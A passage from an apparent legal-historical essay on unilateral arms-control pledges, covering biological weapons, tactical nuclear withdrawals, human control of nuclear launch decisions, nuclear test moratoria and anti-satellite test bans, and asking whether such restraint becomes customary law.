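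Restraint is easier to copy when states give up little, such as a weapon they never wanted, but it is then weak evidence of a legal duty. Giving up something they value is better evidence, but few governments will choose to do so. The most promising case for custom may therefore be restraint that required little sacrifice when states adopted it and much more later, if they kept to it and called it a duty.

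## Renunciations of biological weapons, short-range nuclear weapons and automated launch

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. By April 1972 governments were signing a treaty that banned them. Two later sets of declarations have produced no treaty. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Since 2022, several nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

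### Nixon's decision

The decision began in spring 1969, when Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review of the American chemical and biological weapons programmes. The document summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, then recommended a full study to Nixon. No administration had reviewed the subject thoroughly in more than 15 years.

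The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to fight with biological weapons, but many civilian officials and scientific advisers doubted that the weapons would ever be useful. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. It also had reason to worry that poorer countries would learn from its research how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

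Public opinion was moving the same way. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army proving ground in Utah after a test of nerve gas, a chemical weapon, and the government's use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam drew criticism abroad. A case study summarised in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes Nixon's decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors.

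The United States gave up a working programme. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), scientists at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research centre in Maryland, had developed a usable biological warhead for a missile in 1967, and Nixon's order to stop shocked people on the project. But the National Security Archive notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, perhaps because neither thought he had given up much.

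Nixon's order, the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), told officials to stop using the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and to treat the two separately. The United States would keep its chemical weapons to deter others from using theirs, and promised only not to use them first. It would never use biological weapons, even in retaliation, and would limit its biological research to defence. Researchers could still study the offensive properties of germs as far as defence required. This exception was reasonable, since testing a vaccine against a weapon requires some knowledge of the weapon, but it also made defensive laboratories hard to tell from offensive ones.

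The announcement did not cover toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, such as the one that causes botulism. Toxins do not reproduce or spread from person to person, and some officials wanted to classify them as chemical weapons, which the United States was keeping. In February 1970, Nixon ordered the country to give up producing, stockpiling and using toxins as weapons too, as described in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United States Policy on Toxins*.

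The Army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a little cobra venom despite the President's order. The amount was militarily trivial, though it could have killed thousands of people. Outsiders learned of it only because Congress was investigating the agency for other reasons.

### Did the declaration cause the treaty?

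The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited the use of biological weapons in war, but not their possession. Many of its members had reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and the United States had signed but not ratified it. In July 1969, more than four months before Nixon's announcement, Britain proposed a treaty to ban the weapons themselves.

Nixon tied his decision to the Geneva Protocol and the British draft. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) told reporters that he had just met congressional leaders and hoped the Senate would affirm his decision. He said he would submit the Protocol for the Senate's approval, and he endorsed the British draft's principles and aims.

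Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, the main idea behind the eventual treaty, before Nixon issued his directive, so the Nixon Foundation gives him too much credit when it traces the elimination of biological warfare to that directive. The American announcement did not quickly persuade the Soviet Union, which wanted one treaty on chemical and biological weapons together and changed its position only in March 1971, sixteen months later. The two superpowers submitted identical drafts in August 1971, and the treaty opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

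Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969 was probably necessary for a treaty by 1972. Other governments would have had little reason to sign a ban while the United States went on producing the weapons, and American diplomats could hardly have argued for one. After the renunciation, they had no stockpile to protect. But the treaty also depended on the British draft and the Soviet change of mind. Some of the same pressures contributed to both the renunciation and the treaty, which makes the renunciation's own effect harder to measure.

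Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose, or equipment for delivering them as weapons. Members had to destroy any of these they held within nine months of the treaty's entry into force in March 1975. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

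Nixon's declaration was clear and public enough that it might have bound the United States even without the Biological Weapons Convention, but it would not have bound any other state. More than 180 states have now joined the Convention.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the Convention and then secretly violated it. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines but also developed biological weapons. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people.

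In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak but could not prove it, and Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had continued after the Biological Weapons Convention, and ordered it to stop. Russia then agreed to let British and American teams visit some of its laboratories, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. The United States still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme, and Russia denies it.

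Since 1969, scientists had begun learning to move genes between organisms. Germs that resisted antibiotics or vaccines began to look possible, which increased the temptation to cheat just as the ban was taking effect. The American example had also failed to convince the people best placed to copy it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme better.

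Even so, the Soviet violation did not weaken the legal rule much, because Soviet officials lied about the laboratories and never claimed a right to make biological weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross now lists the ban on using biological weapons as a rule of customary law.

### The presidential initiatives of 1991

Short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons include artillery shells, mines, torpedoes and small bombs meant for a battlefield or for use at sea. By 1991 the United States had much less use for them because the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had collapsed, and American nuclear shells fired from West Germany would have landed in countries that were no longer enemies. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* noted at the time that strategists outside the government had questioned the need for these weapons since late 1989. President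 George H. W. Bush's advisers said he wanted to do something dramatic to show that he was leading on disarmament.

The Soviet state was weakening, and after a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials worried about who would control its thousands of small nuclear warheads scattered across the republics. Negotiating a treaty could have taken years, so Bush acted alone. The Pentagon studied the options for about three weeks, and the White House told other governments only at the last minute.

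In a speech on 27 September 1991, Bush ordered the destruction of all American ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons. The Navy would take its tactical weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, destroying some and storing the rest. Bush also took the strategic bombers and 450 long-range missiles off alert (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *When the Nuke Plan Changed*, 2011). He intended to do all this whatever Moscow did, and invited the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to match it. Koch calls this approach "unilateral-reciprocal" (*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, 2018).

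The response was unusually fast. The French and German leaders welcomed the plan when Bush told them about it shortly before the speech, as did Boris Yeltsin, then president of the Russian republic within the Soviet Union. Koch says Gorbachev was cautious but positive. On 5 October he promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to move the navy's tactical weapons to central storage. On 29 January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Yeltsin confirmed these promises for Russia and added that Russia would eliminate a third of its sea-based tactical weapons and half of its warheads for air-defence missiles.

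Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, explain that Moscow answered quickly for much the same reasons Washington had acted. Its main concern was control of the weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Bush's offer therefore gave Gorbachev a reason to do what he already wanted to do, which makes the Soviet response weaker evidence that restraint spreads by example. But the offer made it easier for him to order the withdrawal, because he could present it as an exchange rather than a retreat.

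### What the initiatives removed, and what nobody checked

NTI, a nonprofit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*, the United States withdrew and destroyed about 2,100 ground-launched weapons. Its total stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979 in four years. The initiatives accounted for most of that fall, although START, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, also contributed.

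The United States put many of the withdrawn naval weapons into storage instead of destroying them, and some warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles stayed there until the government decided in 2010 to retire them. Bush had promised to keep tactical weapons off ships only in "normal circumstances". The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* reads this as an implied right to redeploy them in a crisis. The initiatives also left American bombs for fighter aircraft in Europe, where about 100 remain.

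Neither side could inspect the other. Existing arms treaties mostly dealt with missiles, bombers and silos, which satellites can photograph. A nuclear artillery shell fits in an ordinary bunker, and without inspections outsiders cannot tell whether the bunker is empty. The two governments had never agreed on how many such weapons Russia started with, so even an accurate count today would not show whether it had eliminated the fractions it promised.

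In 2004 an American official said there was considerable concern that Russia had not fully carried out its commitments, particularly on ground-launched weapons. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the measures had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. Russia has also said it cut its tactical arsenal by three-quarters. American officials think it still has between 1,000 and 2,000 such warheads, which could be consistent with the Russian claim, depending on how many it started with. In 2023 President Putin said Russia had begun moving tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, which is hard to reconcile with keeping them in central storage at home.

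Tactical nuclear weapons became more valuable to Russia after 1991, as its conventional forces declined, NATO expanded, and its military planners came to see the weapons as a way to compensate. The United States has moved in the same direction more slowly. Congress has ordered a new nuclear-armed cruise missile for the Navy by 2034, and putting it on submarines at sea in peacetime would reverse part of Bush's withdrawal of such weapons.

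The speeches were probably not legally binding, and NTI describes them as political commitments. The rule from the *Nuclear Tests* cases leaves some room to disagree, since two heads of state had made public and fairly specific promises. But Bush was mainly telling the American public what he had ordered the armed forces to do. The United States and the Soviet Union had also signed START, a binding treaty, only eight weeks before. A court that followed the reasoning about Mali's border would probably infer from their choice of speeches that they did not want another binding agreement. Russia's answer in 2004 supports this reading, although a state accused of breaking a promise has a motive to say that it was never bound.

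### Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons

Computers are used in nuclear decisions long before anyone orders a launch. Satellites and radars detect possible missiles, software interprets the signals, and communication networks carry warnings to leaders and orders back to the forces. Governments call these systems nuclear command, control and communications. Artificial intelligence could be used at any stage, from sorting radar data to recommending targets.

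In 2022 Britain, France and the United States said in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review repeated the policy that October. At a meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

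The difference between the 2022 and 2024 wordings would matter in a case like the false alarm of 1983. A Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong. His role was to inform a decision that others would make. Under the 2022 wording, a human should still do the critical parts of that job, but under the 2024 wording software could do all of it, as long as a person made the final choice.

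Even a system known for automation might satisfy the second wording. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, the system monitored for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with Moscow, but officers in a bunker still had to order the launch. If those accounts are right, Russia could keep a modern version and truthfully say that humans decide.

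Governments seem to give up little through this restraint at present. No leader has an obvious wish to let a computer start a nuclear war, and governments that make these promises can still use AI for much else. The promises could become harder to keep if faster missiles cut the time for a decision to a few minutes, or if a government feared an attack that would kill its leaders before they could order a response.

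### Votes and national positions in 2025 and 2026

The statements led to an attempt at a general rule. In 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urged nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to publish policies under which AI will not start decisions to use the weapons on its own.

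The United Nations vote on the resolution was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan did not vote in favour either.

Britain, France and the United States therefore voted against a text that quoted their own promises with approval. Their votes do not show that they have changed their minds, because the resolution also calls for nuclear disarmament, and its demand covers entire command systems, while the China–US statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports an American complaint about centralised global control of AI, but that complaint concerns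 a separate resolution on military AI in general and does not explain the vote on nuclear command. The votes do make a customary rule harder to establish, since none of the states able to break it supported the only UN resolution that set it out.

Later meetings had the same problem. In May 2026 the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where the nuclear powers might have agreed on common wording, ended without consensus. In June UN members held their first informal exchange on military AI in Geneva, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). In December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the parties' conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

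India went further than it had in the vote when its delegate told a General Assembly committee on 19 October 2026 that India supports the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the same speech, India said it was ready to turn its policy of not using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal arrangement (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026), but it made no such offer about human control.

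The 2025 resolution cites no declaration from the other four nuclear-armed states, Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, although its preamble gives examples and does not survey every government's position. Even if all four had said nothing, their silence would not bind them, because states do not need to respond to other states' promises about their own weapons.

None of these statements claims that international law already requires human control. The 2022 text describes it as a long-standing policy, Biden and Xi described it as a need, and India described it as a principle. The General Assembly used the word "demands", but its resolutions cannot create legal duties. The promises have had some effect on domestic law. In the defence act for 2025, the US Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires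 positive human action.

### Could anyone see a breach?

A foreign government would struggle to detect a breach. The software is secret, and a satellite photograph of a command bunker would look the same whether officers or a program assessed the warnings inside. Even a missile launch would not reveal whether a person had ordered it. Evidence would more likely come from procurement contracts, budget hearings, defectors, or an investigation after an accident.

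People could also disagree about whether some actions broke the pledge. Suppose an AI system puts the probability of an attack at 98 per cent, recommends one response and shows a president that she has four minutes to decide. If she approves the response, a human has made the decision, as Biden and Xi wanted, but she had no time to check the warning and was shown no other option. The General Assembly mentioned this danger when it listed automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, among the technical risks.

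Governments could reduce the uncertainty without exposing secrets by stating how many people must confirm a warning, or by promising that data from at least one sensor system will reach leaders without passing through an AI model. Outsiders could not fully verify such promises, but the promises would be specific enough for a defector or a parliamentary committee to compare with practice. The 2025 resolution calls for nuclear states to report voluntarily to international forums on how they implement their policies. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) argues that rivalry and uneven commitments will limit what the resolution can achieve.

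### Why only biological weapons led to a treaty

Governments gave up fairly little when they made each of the three renunciations, so the size of the sacrifice cannot explain the difference. Verification cannot explain it either, because the Biological Weapons Convention had none. If anything, governments accepted a treaty without inspections in 1972 partly because they did not think the weapons were worth much.

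Nixon wanted a treaty on biological weapons, and a disarmament conference in Geneva was already discussing a British draft. In 1991 Bush announced the withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons in speeches because he did not want to wait for negotiations, and once the most urgent withdrawals were over, neither side had much reason to begin negotiating. There is no widely supported draft treaty on human control of nuclear launch, and the nuclear-armed states have so far declined to endorse even a nonbinding resolution.

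The subject of a promise also affected how easily it could be put into a treaty. A ban on biological weapons can apply equally to every state. Most governments stood to gain from that rule, because any of them might have been attacked with such weapons or had a neighbour that could build them. A common rule would have been harder to write for the 1991 initiatives, which involved two very different arsenals, with different fractions to destroy and store. Human control of nuclear launch is harder still to put into a treaty, because governments would have to agree on what a person must know and do before a decision counts as human.

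Whether a promise was legally binding did not predict whether it would be kept. The Soviet Union broke a binding treaty on biological weapons, while the two presidents removed thousands of nuclear weapons without a treaty. The treaty mattered more once a violation was suspected. Britain and the United States could accuse Moscow of violating it through Biopreparat, and Yeltsin eventually admitted the violation. When the United States complained about tactical nuclear weapons in 2004, Russia could answer that it was under no legal obligation.

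## Moratoria on nuclear tests and anti-satellite missile tests

Governments have unilaterally declared moratoria on nuclear tests and anti-satellite missile tests. These tests are harder to hide than a warhead in a bunker or the software in a command centre, because a large nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, and a missile that destroys a satellite leaves debris that radars can count. The moratoria are therefore good evidence of how voluntary restraint fares when outsiders can usually see a breach.

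### Early pauses, 1958 to 1987

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. It reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain kept testing, which they did. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once test-ban talks began, provided the Soviet Union also refrained. The Soviet Union tested again that autumn. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and after two more Soviet explosions in early November all three nuclear powers stopped testing.

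The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had not agreed how long their pause in nuclear testing would last. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first device in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and it exploded a device on 1 September. Over the next two months it tested more than 50 times, including the largest bomb ever exploded. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers probably began preparing during the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet explosion.

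In 1963 the three powers signed a treaty against testing in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, but kept testing underground. Mikhail Gorbachev began another unilateral moratorium on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to join and extended the moratorium several times. The Reagan administration refused. It said the United States had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of its own tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after the United States had conducted more than 20 tests.

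Gorbachev's moratorium still had one useful result. In 1986 he let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. American officials had long doubted that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own territory.

### How the nuclear powers stopped

The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, after large protests in Kazakhstan. It closed the Semipalatinsk test site there on 29 August 1991, after 456 tests, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). In October 1991, Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium on testing, which Russia later extended, in the same speech that matched President Bush's withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons. France suspended its tests in April 1992.

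Congress required the United States to stop testing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) describes a law, signed by Bush in 1992, that imposed a temporary moratorium and prohibited underground tests after 30 September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date. India did so in 1998, which lifted the prohibition. Since then the American moratorium has depended on the policy of successive presidents. Britain tested at the American site in Nevada, so it had to stop when the United States did.

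France and China stopped only after completing further tests. France resumed testing in September 1995, despite protests and consumer boycotts in many countries, and held six tests before ending its programme in January 1996. China tested until July 1996 and then declared a moratorium. By then the five recognised nuclear powers had learned a great deal from testing, so they gave up less by stopping than they would have in 1958. The United States had carried out 1,054 tests by its own count, and since 1993 it has used computer simulations and laboratory experiments to check that its weapons still work.

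The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was meant to make the halt permanent. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, after India had blocked it in the Geneva conference that negotiated it. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions and provides for a worldwide monitoring network and on-site inspections. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, but remains a signatory. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira explain in *Nuclear Testing* that Russian officials presented the revocation as a response to the American failure to ratify, and said Russia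 would be ready to test if the United States did.

By August 2026 the treaty had 179 ratifications but was still not in force. Signing it nevertheless has some legal effect, because under the law of treaties a state that has signed but not ratified must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. In September 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers stated that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and the UN Security Council recognised their statement in Resolution 2310 (Arms Control Association, *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*, 2026). The United States has since said that it is "not currently pursuing" ratification. Because "currently" leaves open the possibility that it will join, the duty probably still applies to it.

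### Condemnation and sanctions

India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. Neither had signed the test-ban treaty or promised not to test, but other governments punished them anyway. President Clinton cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to both countries, as American law required when any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers exploded a nuclear device. Japan suspended new aid. On 6 June the Security Council unanimously condemned the tests in Resolution 1172 and demanded that both countries conduct no more. The resolution did not identify a rule of law that the tests had broken, so the episode is better evidence of an informal norm than of customary law.

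India and Pakistan both declared moratoria within weeks of their 1998 tests and have kept them. Sanctions alone cannot explain this, because the United States relaxed some within months and lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Later rewards probably helped more in India's case. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports agreed to sell India reactors and fuel for civilian use, after India repeated its promise not to test. Under an American law of 2006, the exemption that allows US nuclear trade with India ends if India tests again, so India would now lose trade that it did not have in 1998.

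North Korea was much harder to influence. After its first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it conduct no more. The resolution was binding, so North Korea had a legal duty to stop, whatever the status of the general norm. It tested five more times, and the Council responded with progressively tougher measures. After the sixth test, on 3 September 2017, the Council banned North Korean textile exports and capped sales of refined oil to the country. In April 2018 Kim Jong Un declared a moratorium, saying that his weapons programme no longer needed tests. At the start of 2020 he said he no longer felt bound by it, but North Korea has not conducted another nuclear test. Kim's 2018 explanation may be true, in which case North Korea stopped for much the same reason as the recognised nuclear powers.

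According to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), Robert Floyd, who heads the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), counts more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen since. Condemnation did not stop a government that was already isolated and badly wanted the bomb. It may have worked better on governments that also wanted trade and recognition.

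Governments have also done much to keep this restraint from becoming customary law. The recognised nuclear powers have mostly described their moratoria as voluntary, and still do. Britain, for example, spoke of maintaining its "voluntary moratorium" at the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre. The 2016 statement and Resolution 2310 lend some support to a customary rule, but they mainly concern signatories' obligations under the test-ban treaty. India has refused to sign that treaty since 1996 and could plausibly claim to be a persistent objector if a customary rule did exist.

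### What counts as zero

The test-ban treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. During the pause of 1958 to 1961, scientists at the American laboratory in Los Alamos secretly ran dozens of experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which officials decided were not weapons tests. The negotiators of the 1990s wanted to close that gap and, after considering whether to allow explosions below some small limit, agreed on a standard of "zero yield".

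This standard depends on whether a chain reaction grows. A nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The reaction is supercritical if each round of splitting causes more splits than the one before, and subcritical if each round causes fewer, so that the reaction dies out. The US State Department understands the treaty to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind. Subcritical experiments remain legal, even when scientists use chemical explosives to compress plutonium. The Congressional Research Service counts 34 of these experiments in the United States since 1992, and American officials plan to hold three a year by the end of the decade.

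All five recognised nuclear powers accept zero yield in principle. The Congressional Research Service confirms this for Britain and France, and in October 2026 the American official Christopher Yeaw acknowledged that all five had agreed on the standard during the negotiations. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed the treaty, so their moratoria do not automatically include it. Even among the five, how the standard applies may be somewhat uncertain. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing*, a paper from the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control specialists, recommends that the United States, Russia and China begin expert talks on how each understands its own moratorium.

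Verification is a more serious problem. The monitoring network has more than 300 stations and detected all six North Korean tests, but it can confidently identify the cause of an event only above about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent. A supercritical experiment may release a tiny fraction of that. A tester can also use decoupling, detonating the device in a large underground chamber so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock. Seismologists may then record a faint tremor and be unable to tell whether it came from a nuclear device, a chemical explosion or an earthquake. On-site inspectors could look for radioactive traces, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force.

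Since 2019 the State Department has said that Russia conducted experiments with more than zero yield, and has raised concerns about China. In February 2026 it accused China of exploding a device at its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. Yeaw said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a probable explosion of magnitude 2.75. According to the Deep Cuts Commission, Floyd first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time. He then added that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far too weak for it to determine their cause. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the data from the CTBTO and other civilian networks inconclusive.

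The American accusation could be true. US officials have put the yield at about 10 tons, roughly a fiftieth of what the network can reliably identify, so China could have carried out the test without seismometers confirming it. The United States may also have secret intelligence. But it has published little that others can check, and the accusation helps its case for resuming tests.

In the repeated-game model, very small tests are unlikely to be detected, but a government also gains less from them than from full-scale tests. It could not safely use them to develop an entirely new type of hydrogen bomb, though Yeaw argues that Russia's experiments could improve its short-range weapons. The greater danger may be that a false alarm leads one government to resume testing even though its rival has kept its word.

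### The American threat to resume

On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Defense Department to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, according to the European Leadership Network's *Tried and tested* (2025). He told reporters that this was appropriate because other countries were testing. Many listeners could not tell whether he meant nuclear explosions or flights of missiles designed to carry warheads. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests were "system tests" with "non-critical explosions", according to Giacomo's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). Such tests would be lawful even under the test-ban treaty. But Wright was describing the tests then under discussion, and did not promise that there would be no others.

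On 31 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on its annual resolution supporting the treaty. InDepthNews reports that 172 states voted for it and only the United States voted against. American diplomats said that parts of the text were inconsistent with US policy or under review.

Russia and China both denied testing. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first. President Putin also told officials to draft proposals on possible preparations for tests. China's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, said in February that his country was keeping its commitment to suspend testing.

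The American statements of February 2026 relied on the norm that Trump had threatened to break. AP's *Kremlin says Russia and US agree* (2026) reports that on 6 February Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the conference that China had concealed its tests because it "recognizes these tests violate test ban commitments". If he was right, China treated the restriction as real even while evading it, as the Soviet Union had with its biological weapons. China's denial also supports the norm, because China did not claim a right to test.

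At the review conference that April and May, the United States tried to remove the passages supporting the test-ban treaty from the draft final document, but other delegations kept them in. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the last draft called on the nuclear powers to ratify the treaty and uphold their moratoria. The conference never adopted it, mainly because of a dispute over Iran. The United States, Britain and France also proposed talks on ways to detect tests of any size, so that nuclear powers would keep to zero yield.

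By October 2026 the American position had hardened. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that officials of the five recognised nuclear powers met in New York early that month but published no result. On 8 October the American mission to the UN held an event there, which it announced by claiming that the norm against testing was "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". A lawyer could later quote that statement to argue against a customary ban. The statement is also hard to reconcile with DiNanno's accusation, because China could only have violated its commitments if they were real.

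So far Trump has not carried out his threat. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, said in September that the administration had taken no active steps during the year to resume explosive tests, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. The government estimates that it would need two to three years to prepare a fully instrumented test. American officials have also held quiet talks with China about nuclear weapons. CNN reported that the two sides discussed visiting each other's test sites, although Chinese officials denied having proposed visits.

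In a speech published by the CTBTO (2026), Floyd warned of a world in which suspected tests "are not even worth debating". Governments were still arguing in 2026 about one faint tremor from six years earlier. They would have had no reason to argue over a single tremor in the 1960s, when the nuclear powers tested dozens of times a year.

### Missiles that destroy satellites

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies straight to a satellite from the Earth's surface or an aircraft, without going into orbit. Four countries have used one to destroy a satellite of their own. The United States did so in 1985 and 2008, China in 2007, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021.

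Debris from anti-satellite missile tests can damage anyone's satellites. China hit an old weather satellite more than 800 kilometres up, and trackers have since catalogued more than 3,000 pieces, most of which are still in orbit. Russia's test took place at a lower altitude, where air drag brings debris down sooner. The US military counted more than 1,500 trackable pieces on the first day, and the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, sheltered in their capsules.

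On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States "commits not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing". The commitment is narrow because it covers only testing, so the United States can still build such missiles, keep them and use them in a war. It can also test them without destroying anything, by firing one past a satellite or at an empty point in space. The term "direct-ascent" excludes weapons already in orbit, and the commitment does not mention lasers, jamming or cyberattacks. The United States can also continue to fire interceptors at ballistic missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that these interceptors and anti-satellite missiles need nearly the same technology, and that a satellite can be the easier target because its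 path is predictable.

*Golden Dome*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, describes the commitment as a promise that any administration can drop. That is probably right politically. Legally, the United States is arguably bound, since the statement was public and specific, had no end date and used the word "commits". But the White House said at the time that it wanted to establish a norm of responsible behaviour, and a vice president, unlike a president, does not automatically have the authority to commit a state. A court that read the statement narrowly could easily conclude that it was only a statement of policy.

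### Who copied the American pledge

On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 77/41, which calls on all states to make the same commitment. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained, so the United States was the only one of the four testing states to vote for it.

Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea were among the first states to copy the pledge, and all members of the European Union eventually joined. The number of states that had made the pledge reached 38 by January 2025 and seems to have stopped there. The EU still gave the figure as 38 in a more recent statement in The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space*, and the Lowy Institute wrote of about three dozen in October 2026. More than a hundred governments therefore voted for the resolution but have not made the promise it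 asks for. Many of them may see no point because they have no missiles that could reach a satellite. Others think the pledge is too narrow.

Satellite operators have also supported the moratorium on anti-satellite missile tests. The Secure World Foundation, an American nonprofit, organised a statement in which space companies backed the commitments and urged more governments to make them. These companies benefit from less debris in orbit, and some have valuable government customers. However, they cannot stop a military test, and their statement does not count as state practice.

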